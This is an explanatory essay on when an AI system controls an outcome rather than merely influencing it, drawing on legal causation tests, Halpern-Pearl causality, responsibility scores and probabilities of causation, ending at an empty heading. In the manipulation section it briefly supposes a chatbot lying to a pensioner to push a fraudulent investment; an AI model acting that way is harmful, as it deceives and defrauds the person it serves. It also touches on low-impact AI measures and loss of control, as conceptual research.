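# When an AI System Controls an Outcome and When It Only Influences It

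## Why definitions of manipulation, responsibility and impact need this line

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to an outcome without controlling it. A chatbot that mentions a rain forecast has some effect on whether its user takes an umbrella. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude has a much stronger effect on where the aircraft flies. Influence, or contribution, is any causal part in an outcome, however small. Control is a stronger relation, and philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what makes it stronger.

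The disagreement affects manipulation, responsibility and impact, three terms that people use to judge AI systems. Each requires some causal link between the AI and an outcome. If influence is enough, every reply an AI gives qualifies. Almost nothing qualifies if the AI must have complete control, settling the outcome regardless of what anyone or anything else does, because nearly every outcome also depends on other people, working machinery or luck.

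### Three terms with the same gap

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that deliberately gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Without the condition about reasoning, manipulation would include ordinary help. If a tenant asks a chatbot which of two flats is nearer the station, gets a true answer and rents the nearer one, the chatbot has influenced what the tenant did and would count as having manipulated the tenant. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that even plain facts can change what a person wants. A definition that required complete control would exclude clear cases of manipulation. If a chatbot lies to a pensioner and talks him into a fraudulent investment, it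 would not count as having manipulated him, because his daughter might have rung in time or the bank might have blocked the payment.

Common objections to manipulation already involve the idea of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. The same report notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

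Causing an outcome is also not enough to make someone responsible for it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the case of a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. The guest caused it, but nobody would hold the guest responsible. Requiring complete control, however, would excuse too many agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with outcomes that several agents bring about jointly, such as a collision between vehicles. If two self-driving cars both enter a junction too fast, and the crash would not have happened had either slowed down, neither car completely controlled the crash, so a definition that required complete control would excuse both.

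Beckers handles the hotel guest by adding a knowledge condition, which requires roughly that the agent should have been able to foresee the outcome. This helps with the light switch but not with the flats, since a chatbot could easily foresee that a true answer would decide the matter. Beckers also has a control condition, but it applies only to the action, and he assumes that an AI meets it whenever its program runs correctly. The condition therefore covers the flick of the switch but leaves open whether the agent controlled anything that followed.

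The third term is impact. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that lose points for changing the world more than their task requires, which calls for a measure of how much they change. Such a measure is difficult to define because everything an AI does or leaves undone has some physical effect, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) notes. *Safe impact measure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calculates that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. If every such effect counts in full, all actions get the same maximum impact score, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* concludes that the penalty then makes no difference. For example, if one plan is worth 10 points to the AI and a gentler plan is worth 7, taking 100 points from each still leaves the first plan ahead by 3.

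Counting only outcomes the AI completely controls would make the measure useless in a different way. An AI that cut the power to a hospital would count as having no impact on the patients' survival, since their survival also depended on the back-up generators. Yudkowsky asks for a measure that captures every change people might care about without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact.

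Requiring a large influence does not seem to be enough to repair all three definitions. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice rather than Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein would not call it high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close.

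*How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, although extreme manipulation does differ from explanation. It takes a similar view of low impact. But anyone who wants to rule out the extreme cases still needs a way to tell which cases are more extreme.

The phrase "AI control" often refers to people restraining AI systems, which is a different subject. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writers on that subject rarely define control. It proposes that someone has control when they can choose goals that are achievable but not certain to come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. This describes being "in control" in general, rather than a link between one act and one outcome, but two parts of it still apply here. The outcome must not be certain anyway, so a person whose goal is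 that the sun rise tomorrow controls nothing. Success must also be reliable, so a person who gets what they want once, by luck, does not control much.

### An assistant, a manager and a contract

In an invented example, a company has an AI assistant that reads contracts and recommends approval or rejection. A manager sees the recommendation and decides, and the assistant cannot sign anything itself. The manager approves 90% of contracts when the company sets the assistant to recommend approval, and 20% of the same kind of contracts when the company sets it to recommend rejection.

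Does the assistant control whether a contract goes through? Only the manager can sign, and the manager sometimes goes against the assistant's advice. But the company can change what the manager usually does by changing a setting.

Real workplaces have similar arrangements. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. It is less clear whether that review leaves the decision with the human. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) reports a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people in which some AI recommendations favoured candidates of a particular race. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI selected candidates across groups at equal rates, while people with a biased AI picked its favoured candidates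 up to 90% of the time.

The participants in that experiment were not human resources professionals, but for *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States. The recruiters believed they had final authority, yet generative AI tools were defining job qualifications, drafting interview criteria and summarising candidates' answers, so the tools had shaped the material before anyone made a decision. Interviews like these can show where AI enters the work, but finding out how many candidates would have got a different result with a different summary requires a comparison like the one in the experiment.

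### Outcomes, causal models and interventions

An outcome is an event or state of affairs, described at a stated level of detail. "The contract goes through" is a different outcome from "the manager approves the contract before lunch on Tuesday, with clause 14 struck out", and an assistant might have strong control over the first but hardly any over the second. Courts are similarly careful about how they describe a cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it may be relevant to a negligence claim that Smith drove at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area, but irrelevant that the car was a Mercedes.

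To work out what would have happened otherwise, researchers often use a causal model: a set of variables, with equations that state how each depends on the others. Beckers sets out the formal version. Some variables stand for background conditions that the model does not explain, and the equations determine the rest. The contract case needs only a few:

- U is the background: the contents of the contract, the manager's experience and mood, and whatever else bears on the matter.
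- R is the recommendation. Normally it depends on U, since the assistant reads the contract.
- D is the manager's decision, which depends on both R and U.

For a fixed background, the equations give one recommendation, R, and one decision, D. We need percentages because the background varies from one contract to the next. "90%" means that with R held at "approve", D is approval in 90 out of 100 such situations.

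Holding R at a value is an intervention. It replaces the equation that normally determines the recommendation with a fixed value and leaves the equation for the manager's decision unchanged. We then solve the equations again.

Setting the recommendation is different from observing what usually happens. Suppose a second manager never opens the recommendations, but reads every contract and judges it well. Because the assistant also judges well, the company's records will show that this manager nearly always approves what it recommends, and someone might conclude that the assistant is very influential. An intervention would correct that mistake, because if the company set the assistant to recommend the opposite, the second manager's decisions would stay the same. The 90% and 20% for the first manager are results of interventions, which is why the company sets the recommendation in that case.

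The same method applies to a single contract that the manager has already signed. We keep the background as it was that day, change the recommendation to rejection, and compute D from its equation. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine the result, because they describe many contracts rather than the circumstances of this one.

### Having control and exercising it

A person can get exactly the outcome they intended without controlling it. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has never hit a home run. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit one, swings, and hits one. If the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster, he might well have missed.

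For Shepherd, a person's control over carrying out an intention is their success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which they have that intention and try to carry it out. Bill throws darts in 100 such circumstances and hits the bullseye 11 times, so his success rate is 0.11. He lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. How much control Bill has therefore depends on how precisely one describes the outcome and on which circumstances go into the set. A hundred throws in a quiet room would give a different rate from a hundred in a crowded pub.

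Having control means being able to settle an outcome, and exercising control means settling it. Bill still has his skill when the darts are in the drawer. Likewise, the assistant might be able to sway the manager, but if the company has it pass contracts on without comment, it exercises no control over the decision, however much it has. The question of what an AI did to a particular user concerns the exercise of control, while the question of what an AI could do given the chance concerns having it, and evidence on one may not answer the other.

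Shepherd's account starts from intentions, which an AI system may or may not have. An engineer can still choose a target, such as "the manager approves", and measure how often the system reaches it when set to try, without first settling whether the system has intentions. This success rate may leave out part of what Shepherd means by control.

### The two questions courts ask

Courts have dealt with the limits of responsibility for influence for much longer than AI researchers have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The resulting child grows up and murders someone. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but the law does not hold the doctor responsible for it.

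Many legal systems therefore divide the inquiry in two. The first question is whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, meaning that it contributed to the harm at all. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) applied that test in a drug case, Burrage v. United States, where it gave the words "results from" their ordinary meaning. The second question is whether the conduct was a legal cause, or proximate cause, which is one that can make the defendant liable. *Causation in the Law*, a separate essay from the encyclopedia entry of the same title, collects phrases judges have used to reject a contribution at this stage, such as that it is not "operative and substantial", is "too indirect" or is "insignificant".

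The first question is about influence, and the second is about something more, though not always control. The law sometimes holds people responsible for advising, encouraging or helping someone else to do harm, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongful act without having caused it. So a finding of liability does not show that the liable party controlled the outcome.

Legal theorists also disagree about what kind of question the second one is. Causal minimalists think that only the first is really about causation, and that the second is about policy, such as the fairest way to share a risk. *Causation in the Law* replies that this does not follow. Lawmakers choose which contributions count, but the differences between those contributions may still be causal. After all, making responsibility depend on causal contribution was also a choice. Outside the courts, too, a line between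 control and influence could turn out to be a decision about whom to blame if the minimalists are right, whereas if the reply is right, the line could at least follow real differences in how an outcome came about.

### The conditions proposed

Proposals for what turns influence into control draw on five conditions, some of them singly and some in combination:

- Making a difference: had the AI acted otherwise, the outcome would not have happened or would have been less likely.
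- Robustness: the AI's act would still have produced the outcome if the surrounding circumstances had been different.
- Power in both directions: the AI could bring the outcome about and could also prevent it.
- Aiming: the AI acted as it did because the act would lead to the outcome.
- No free human choice in between: after the AI acted, no person freely decided whether the outcome would follow.

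Anyone who applies these conditions may also have to choose a baseline, the alternative course of events to compare with the actual one. For the contract, the baseline could be that the assistant recommended the opposite, that it made no recommendation, or that the company never installed it.

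## Making a difference to the outcome, and how much

The simplest way to check whether an act made a difference is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If it would not have, the act is a but-for cause of the outcome.

The manager approves two contracts on the assistant's recommendation. The first is a routine renewal that the manager would have signed whatever the assistant recommended. The second is a large purchase that the manager would have turned down if the assistant had advised against it. The recommendation is a but-for cause of only the second approval.

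### The but-for test in court

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, and criminal law normally start from this test. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died in 2010 after a binge in which he injected stolen oxycodone and then heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Burrage faced at least 20 years in prison if the death resulted from the heroin. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count because there was no evidence that Banka would have lived without the heroin.

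The Court compared two baseball games in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team goes on to win. If the score is 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. If the score is 5–2, it would be odd to say that it did.

A but-for cause need not be the only cause, or even a large one. If someone poisons a man already weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it. The Court also noted that the 1–0 victory depended on the league's decision to schedule the game. That decision is therefore a but-for cause of the victory, just as the home run is, though the league had no control over who won.

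### Two fires

The test can also leave out causes that seem obvious. In 1927 the Wisconsin courts considered a case in which two fires had merged before reaching the plaintiff's property and burning it down. Sparks from a railway locomotive had started one fire, and nobody knew who had started the other. Either fire would have destroyed the property alone, so the railway could truthfully say that the property would have burned without its fire, and whoever started the other could have said the same. This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has two or more causes that are each enough without the others.

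Justice Owen (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, held the railway liable for the entire loss. He reasoned that if each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. The railway might still escape liability if it could prove that the other fire had started naturally, for instance from lightning, or had been so much larger that it absorbed the railway's fire.

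The lightning exception is hard to explain by causation alone, since the railway's fire would have been just as hot however the other one started. The exception makes more sense as a decision about who should bear a loss that would have happened without anyone's wrongdoing. The size exception, by contrast, concerns what each fire contributed.

Describing the outcome in more detail is a poor way to save the but-for test. It would make the railway's fire a cause, because without that fire the property would not have burned in exactly the way it did. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, reject this approach for a siege in London in which three police marksmen each fired a shot that was enough to kill a man, because the question was whether the man died, and small differences in how he died do not bear on that. The approach would also count far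 too many things as causes. If the outcome is "the manager approves the contract at 11:42", an assistant that takes an extra minute to load becomes a cause of it.

### Repairing the test

Another option is to ask whether the act was a substantial factor in the outcome, instead of what would have happened without it. Two fires of similar size would both qualify. Several American state courts use some version of this test in criminal cases, but it is unclear how large a contribution must be to count as substantial. In the Burrage case, the government argued that a contribution should be enough unless it was "too insubstantial", but could not tell the U.S. Supreme Court where that limit lay. The Court also found that judges had applied such tests in conflicting ways. In 1893, a Texas court accepted a material contribution even if other acts would have produced the result on their own. In 1991,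 an Arkansas court would not find causation where the other causes were clearly enough to produce the result and the defendant's act clearly was not.

The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a more exact test, in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's work as the most successful and influential of its time on this subject.

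To apply this to the railway's fire, we consider it together with the wind and the dry ground, leaving out the other fire. That set is enough to burn the property down, but the wind and the dry ground alone are not, so the railway's fire is a cause. By the same reasoning, the other fire is a cause too.

In Beckers's formal version of the test, a set of variables with their actual values is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the remaining variables take. If F₁ and F₂ are the fires and H is the destruction of the property, then H = F₁ or F₂. F₁ alone guarantees H whatever F₂ is, and the empty set does not, so F₁ is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is F₂.

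Under the NESS test, a very small contribution can count as a cause. In an invented example, a tank bursts if it receives 61 litres or more. Ann and Ben each pour in 60 litres at the same moment, and Cara pours in one. None of them is a but-for cause, because any two of the three contributions come to at least 61 litres. But Ann's water and Cara's together are just enough to burst the tank, and Ann's alone is not. Cara's litre is therefore a NESS cause of the burst, even though the three together poured in almost twice the amount needed.

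Human decisions are a more serious difficulty for a test that relies on sufficient sets. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say that reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes exist mainly for inorganic physical processes. Diseases do not develop in such regular ways, and human decisions are even less regular. In the causal model of the contract, the recommendation and the background together determine what the manager does, so the model contains a sufficient set, but in practice nobody can list everything in that background.

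The formal test above can also give the wrong result when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A model that records only who threw has the same equation as the two fires, since the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. Applied to this model, the test would count Billy's throw as a cause, although his rock never hit the bottle.

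The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that deals with such cases. It has gone through three versions. In the newest, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the act, the outcome does not happen.
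3. No smaller part of the act would meet the second condition. This keeps out irrelevant additions, such as Suzy sneezing as she threw.

The set in the second condition can be empty, in which case the condition is the but-for test. For Suzy's throw, the set contains one variable, whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, which it did not. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

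The same could happen with two AI assistants. Suppose the manager reads the first assistant's recommendation and opens the second's only if the first doesn't arrive. Both assistants recommend approving the contract, and the manager approves it. The manager would have approved it without the first assistant, but that assistant's recommendation is still a cause of the approval, and the second's is not.

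The case of the two fires is different. When both are burning, we can't make the property's fate depend on just one of them by holding other variables at their actual values. Under the newest version, the pair of fires is therefore the cause, and each fire is only part of it. Under the earlier versions, we may, within limits, suppose that the other fire never started, so each fire is a cause by itself. Each fire is also a cause under the newest version if the model has extra variables that record whether one fire or both burned the property. Halpern thinks it should be, because someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the property burned. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

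The NESS and Halpern–Pearl approaches are closely related. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with the Halpern–Pearl one. These conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. Beckers thinks the Halpern–Pearl definition still fails on two kinds of example, and prefers a NESS test with a further counterfactual condition.

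These repairs add causes that the but-for test misses, but they do not remove those that seem too slight. Under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, every but-for cause is still a cause, including the league's decision to schedule the game. A measure of how much difference an act made might do better.

### Counting changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being decisive. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

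If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six voters in the majority scores 1. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter scores 1/501. By the same formula, each of the two fires scores 1/2 and each of the three marksmen scores 1/3.

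Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* that the scores depend on what counts as one change. In Chockler and Halpern's example, voters can switch sides, and each of the eleven scores 1/6. If they could only support the candidate or stay at home, ten would have to stay at home before the last one's vote decided the outcome, so each would score 1/11.

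The formula can also give large and small contributions the same score. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes voters who control several votes each and may split them. A voter with a single vote can score 1/2 even if another voter on the same side controls 1,000, because one change, an even split of the 1,000, would make the single vote decisive. Ann and Cara also both score 1/2 for the burst tank, because if Ben had poured nothing, the tank would have burst only with both Ann's 60 litres and Cara's one.

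Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each thinks he has a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

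Lagnado and colleagues found that people's judgments of responsibility reflect both whether someone's contribution turned out to be decisive and how important it seemed before anyone acted. The two can differ, as they did in a 2012 city council election in Kentucky, where Bobby McDonald and his opponent each received 669 votes. McDonald's wife, Katie, woke up ten minutes before the polls closed and didn't vote after he told her not to bother. Her staying at home was decisive, so it scores 1 for the tie, but nobody could have expected that beforehand.

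### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Counting changes requires a full model of one case. For the contracts, we have only the manager's two approval rates, 90% after advice to approve and 20% after advice to reject. Pearl defined three probabilities that can be worked out from figures like these under certain assumptions, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the formulas:

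- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the act, given that both did happen.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the act would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the outcome would happen with the act and would not happen without it.

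We first assume that there is no contract the manager would approve if the assistant advised rejection but reject if it advised approval. Then, out of every 100 contracts, the manager would approve 20 whatever the assistant advised, because 20 are approved even when it advises rejection. The manager would reject another 10 either way and follow the recommendation on the other 70.

| Contracts out of 100 | If the assistant recommends approval | If it recommends rejection |
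|---|---|---|
| 20 | Manager approves | Manager approves |
| 70 | Manager approves | Manager rejects |
| 10 | Manager rejects | Manager rejects |

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is therefore 0.70. Of the 90 contracts that go through when the assistant recommends approval, 70 would have failed if it had recommended rejection, so the probability of necessity is 70/90, or about 0.78. Of the 80 contracts that fail when the assistant recommends rejection, 70 would have gone through if it had recommended approval, so the probability of sufficiency is 70/80, or about 0.88.

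Let a be the probability of the outcome with the act and b its probability without the act. Then PNS = a − b, PN = (a − b)/a and PS = (a − b)/(1 − b). These values depend on the baseline, because b would be different if the comparison were with no recommendation at all.

These formulas rest on two assumptions. One is that nothing else affects both the recommendation and the decision. This holds if the company sets the recommendation without looking at the contract, but not for ordinary records, in which the assistant recommends approval for better contracts.

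The other assumption is that the assistant's advice never puts the manager off. Suppose instead that the manager distrusts the assistant about property leases and does the opposite of what it advises. The overall figures of 90% and 20% are consistent with up to 10 such contracts in every 100. We can then calculate only ranges: 0.70 to 0.80 for PNS, about 0.78 to 0.89 for PN, and about 0.88 to 1 for PS. The formulas give the lowest value in each range.

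Such probabilities are also useful for studying persuasion more widely. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), a study of televised election debates, shows that under certain assumptions a standard measure of persuasion equals the probability of sufficiency. With one of those assumptions replaced by another, the observed figures give only an upper limit, and the true value could be zero. A company might also want separate figures for each type of contract but have few examples of some types. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) tries to use groups with enough data to predict the upper and lower limits for groups with too little.

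### Measuring influence in bits

Another approach, from information theory, measures how much knowing the recommendation reduces uncertainty about the decision. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the assistant recommends approval and rejection equally often, the manager approves 55% of contracts overall. Someone who knew only that would have about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the next decision. If they also knew the recommendation, they would have about 0.60 bits on average. The difference, about 0.40 bits, is called mutual information.

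Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use these quantities to divide responsibility between a person and a machine. They reject the 1/(k + 1) formula for designing systems because it applies to one known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs an average over future events. They define the human's share as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the final action, Y is the machine's contribution, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For the manager, this gives 0.60/0.99, or about 60%, which leaves about 40% for the assistant.

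Douer and Meyer apply their model to a simplified weapon system that classifies what it detects as a target or not. They find that the human's share is often low even in systems that give people major functions, and conclude that a policy of keeping humans "in the loop" can mislead. The operator of the weapon system can always override it, but one who always followed its classification would have a share of zero.

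However, the measure gives some odd results as a guide to control. It changes with how often the machine gives each recommendation, even if the human's response to each stays the same. If the assistant recommended approval 95% of the time, the mutual information would fall from 0.40 bits to about 0.09, and the manager's share would rise to about 84%.

The formula can also count agreement as influence. Suppose the second manager never opens the assistant's recommendations, but the two agree 95% of the time and each favours half the contracts. The formula would give this manager a share of only about 29%, although the assistant has no effect on the decisions.

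### How much is enough in law

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm. If "caused" means "was a but-for cause of", this requires a probability of necessity (PN) above 0.5. Under the two assumptions above, PN equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The relative risk is the probability of the harm with the act divided by its probability without the act. A relative risk above 2 therefore makes PN greater than 0.5, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used that threshold. For the assistant, the relative risk is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If an approved contract turned out badly, the manager would more likely than not have rejected it had the assistant made the opposite recommendation.

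Even when the relative risk is below 2, the act may still be more likely than not to have been a cause. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 out of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 out of 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a probability of only 0.125 that the drug was necessary for his death. But the example also includes patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of 1,000 who did not, 28 died.

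According to the experiment, 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The probability that the drug was necessary for the man's death is therefore 1.

The threshold of 0.5 can also leave people without compensation when someone has clearly reduced their chances. Suppose a doctor's delay cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, and the patient dies. The risk of death rose from 60% to 75%, so the probability that the delay was necessary for the death is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, and the family would lose under the ordinary standard. Some courts instead allow a claim for loss of chance, treating the lost 15 percentage points as a harm the doctor caused.

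Small contributions raise a separate problem. In the Burrage case, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. Under the same two assumptions, these increases correspond to probabilities of necessity of about 0.33, 0.13 and 0.05, all well below even the civil standard. But the probability of necessity does not measure whether a contribution is small in amount, as Cara's litre was. A court that accepted Owen's exception for a fire absorbed by a far larger one might excuse Cara on similar grounds.

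### Whether causation comes in degrees

None of these scores shows that causation itself comes in degrees. The legal theorists Michael Moore and Jane Stapleton think it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore holds that something can contribute more or less to an outcome, and Stapleton holds that it can be more or less involved in one. This view is attractive when several fires or pollutants merge, because we can compare how much each contributed to the result. Critics reply that the view depends on already knowing what a cause is. We have to know that a fire contributed before we can ask how much, and that seems to require a test of necessity or sufficiency.

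Chockler and Halpern show that one can use degrees without siding with Moore and Stapleton. In Chockler and Halpern's framework, an act either is a cause or is not, and the score measures its degree of responsibility. But this score does not measure what Moore and Stapleton have in mind, since Ann and Cara have the same score even though Ann poured in sixty times as much water.

Contributions to the tank are easy to compare because litres add up, but contributions are harder to compare when causes work only in combination. If a forest burns only when someone drops a match and the ground is dry, there is no obvious way to say what share of the fire came from the match. Similarly, the manager would have rejected the large purchase without the assistant's recommendation, so the contract needed both the recommendation and the manager's approval, and neither contributed a measurable portion of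 the result.

Anyone who says an AI was "60% responsible" for a decision needs to explain what the number measures. It could be how many changes would have made the AI decisive, how often the outcome would have been different, or how well the AI's output predicts what people do. One of these can be high while another is low.

### High scores without control

Making a difference does separate influence from no influence, if one looks closely enough. An assistant can have influence even when its average effect is low. If a manager followed the assistant's advice on half of all contracts and did the opposite on the other half, the approval rate would be 50% whether the assistant recommended approval or rejection. The difference between the two rates and the mutual information would both be zero, even though the recommendation decided every case.

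But a high score is not enough for control. Katie McDonald's missed vote has the highest possible degree of responsibility for the tied election, but it was not a way of steering an election. The same is true of the breakfast in Armstrong and Levinstein's example, if the voter would otherwise have chosen Bob. Averages over many cases are less sensitive to a single accident, but they still do not show which changes in circumstances the influence would survive.

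Averages can be just as high when the assistant is not steering the outcome. Suppose a software fault makes it recommend approval when a contract has an even number of pages and rejection when it has an odd number. Half the contracts have an even number of pages, and the manager does not notice the fault and responds as before. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are still 0.78 and 0.88, and the recommendation still carries about 0.40 bits of information about the decision. The assistant makes as much difference to the company's contracts as before, but which ones it helps get approved now depends on their page count.

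## Whether the outcome would survive a change of circumstances

Katie McDonald's missed vote settled an election, but only because the other votes happened to be tied. If ten more people had voted for her husband's opponent, her staying at home would have made no difference. On one proposal, she therefore did not control the result, because control is robust causation. On this view, an AI controls an outcome to the extent that it would still have brought the outcome about in different circumstances.

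### Sensitive and insensitive causes

The philosopher David Lewis drew the distinction behind this proposal, and Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, developed it. In a simple case, to say that one event caused another is to make two claims:

- If the cause happened, the effect would happen.
- If the cause had not happened, the effect would not have happened.

The but-for test uses the second claim, that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Woodward is mainly interested in the first, that the effect would occur if the cause did. The causation is insensitive if the first claim would stay true under many changes in the circumstances, and sensitive if it would stay true under only a few.

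In Lewis's example, he writes a strong reference that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have had that job takes another, displacing someone else, and so on. All these people meet different partners and have different children, so some people are born, and eventually die, who would never have existed without the letter. Each of those deaths passes the but-for test. But if one great-grandfather had spent a little less time in a certain bar, his great-grandchild would never have been born, and the letter would not have led to that death. A point-blank shot through the heart, by contrast, would kill in almost any ordinary circumstances.

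The second claim is quite secure in the case of the letter. In most situations where Lewis doesn't write it, the great-grandchild never exists and so never dies. The letter is therefore a but-for cause of the death under a wide range of circumstances, yet writing it seems nothing like killing someone.

The length of the chain does not explain the contrast, because the shot would cause the death just as reliably if we listed a dozen physiological steps between them. Woodward also leaves open whether very sensitive causes are really causes, or are causes that lack something else, such as control. Defining control as insensitive causation goes further than he does.

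### Two assistants

Suppose that at each of two companies, a manager raises one of ten equally likely objections to every contract and rejects the contract unless someone answers the objection. The first company's assistant always sends the same message, which covers price, delivery and warranty. The second company's assistant waits for the objection and writes a reply to it. It can answer every objection except the tenth, which is that the company has frozen all spending.

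Today both managers object to the price, read their assistant's message, and approve the contract. Each message is a but-for cause of the approval, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The probability of necessity is also 1 for both, since no contract goes through without a message. But the first assistant would have succeeded with only 3 of the 10 objections, and the second with 9. Their probabilities of sufficiency are 0.3 and 0.9, so only the second assistant seems to control whether contracts go through.

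The second assistant's message today dealt only with the price, so it would have failed against any of the other nine objections. The message itself was therefore more fragile than the first assistant's. But the second assistant would still have succeeded if the manager had raised a different objection, because it would have written a different message. A test that holds the act fixed and varies the circumstances can therefore give the wrong answer about a system that adapts, unless we describe the act broadly, for instance as "answering the manager's objection".

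### Success that an agent could repeat

Shepherd's success rate, which gave Bill 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, avoids this problem because it counts how often the same agent succeeds across the circumstances. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) adds a version that holds only the goal fixed, so it can compare agents who pursue the same goal by different plans. With approval as the goal, the first assistant scores 0.3 and the second 0.9.

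*Control* (Kearns) proposes a similar measure, on which an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's wanting or intending it makes it probable, provided that this attitude also causes it in the right way. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) describes a stricter account by Markos Valaris, which requires the agent to succeed in every relevant circumstance in which the agent tries. On Valaris's account, the second assistant has no control over approvals if a spending freeze is a relevant possibility.

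An agent with a high success rate may still fail to exercise control on a particular occasion. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Jones tries to shoot a man and misses by a mile, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Even if Jones were an excellent marksman, this death would be an accident. For Shepherd, an agent exercises control only if the result falls within the agent's normal range and comes about in a way that normally produces the agent's successes. If the second assistant's message crashed the manager's computer, and the manager approved the contract by mistake while restarting it, the assistant would have had control without exercising it.

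Someone can exercise control the first time they try something, as long as they would succeed again in similar circumstances. A failure can also involve as much control as a success. Shepherd imagines a basketball player who makes half his free throws. If he makes one and misses the next because of random variation in an otherwise identical process, he exercised the same degree of control both times.

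### Disturbing the outcome

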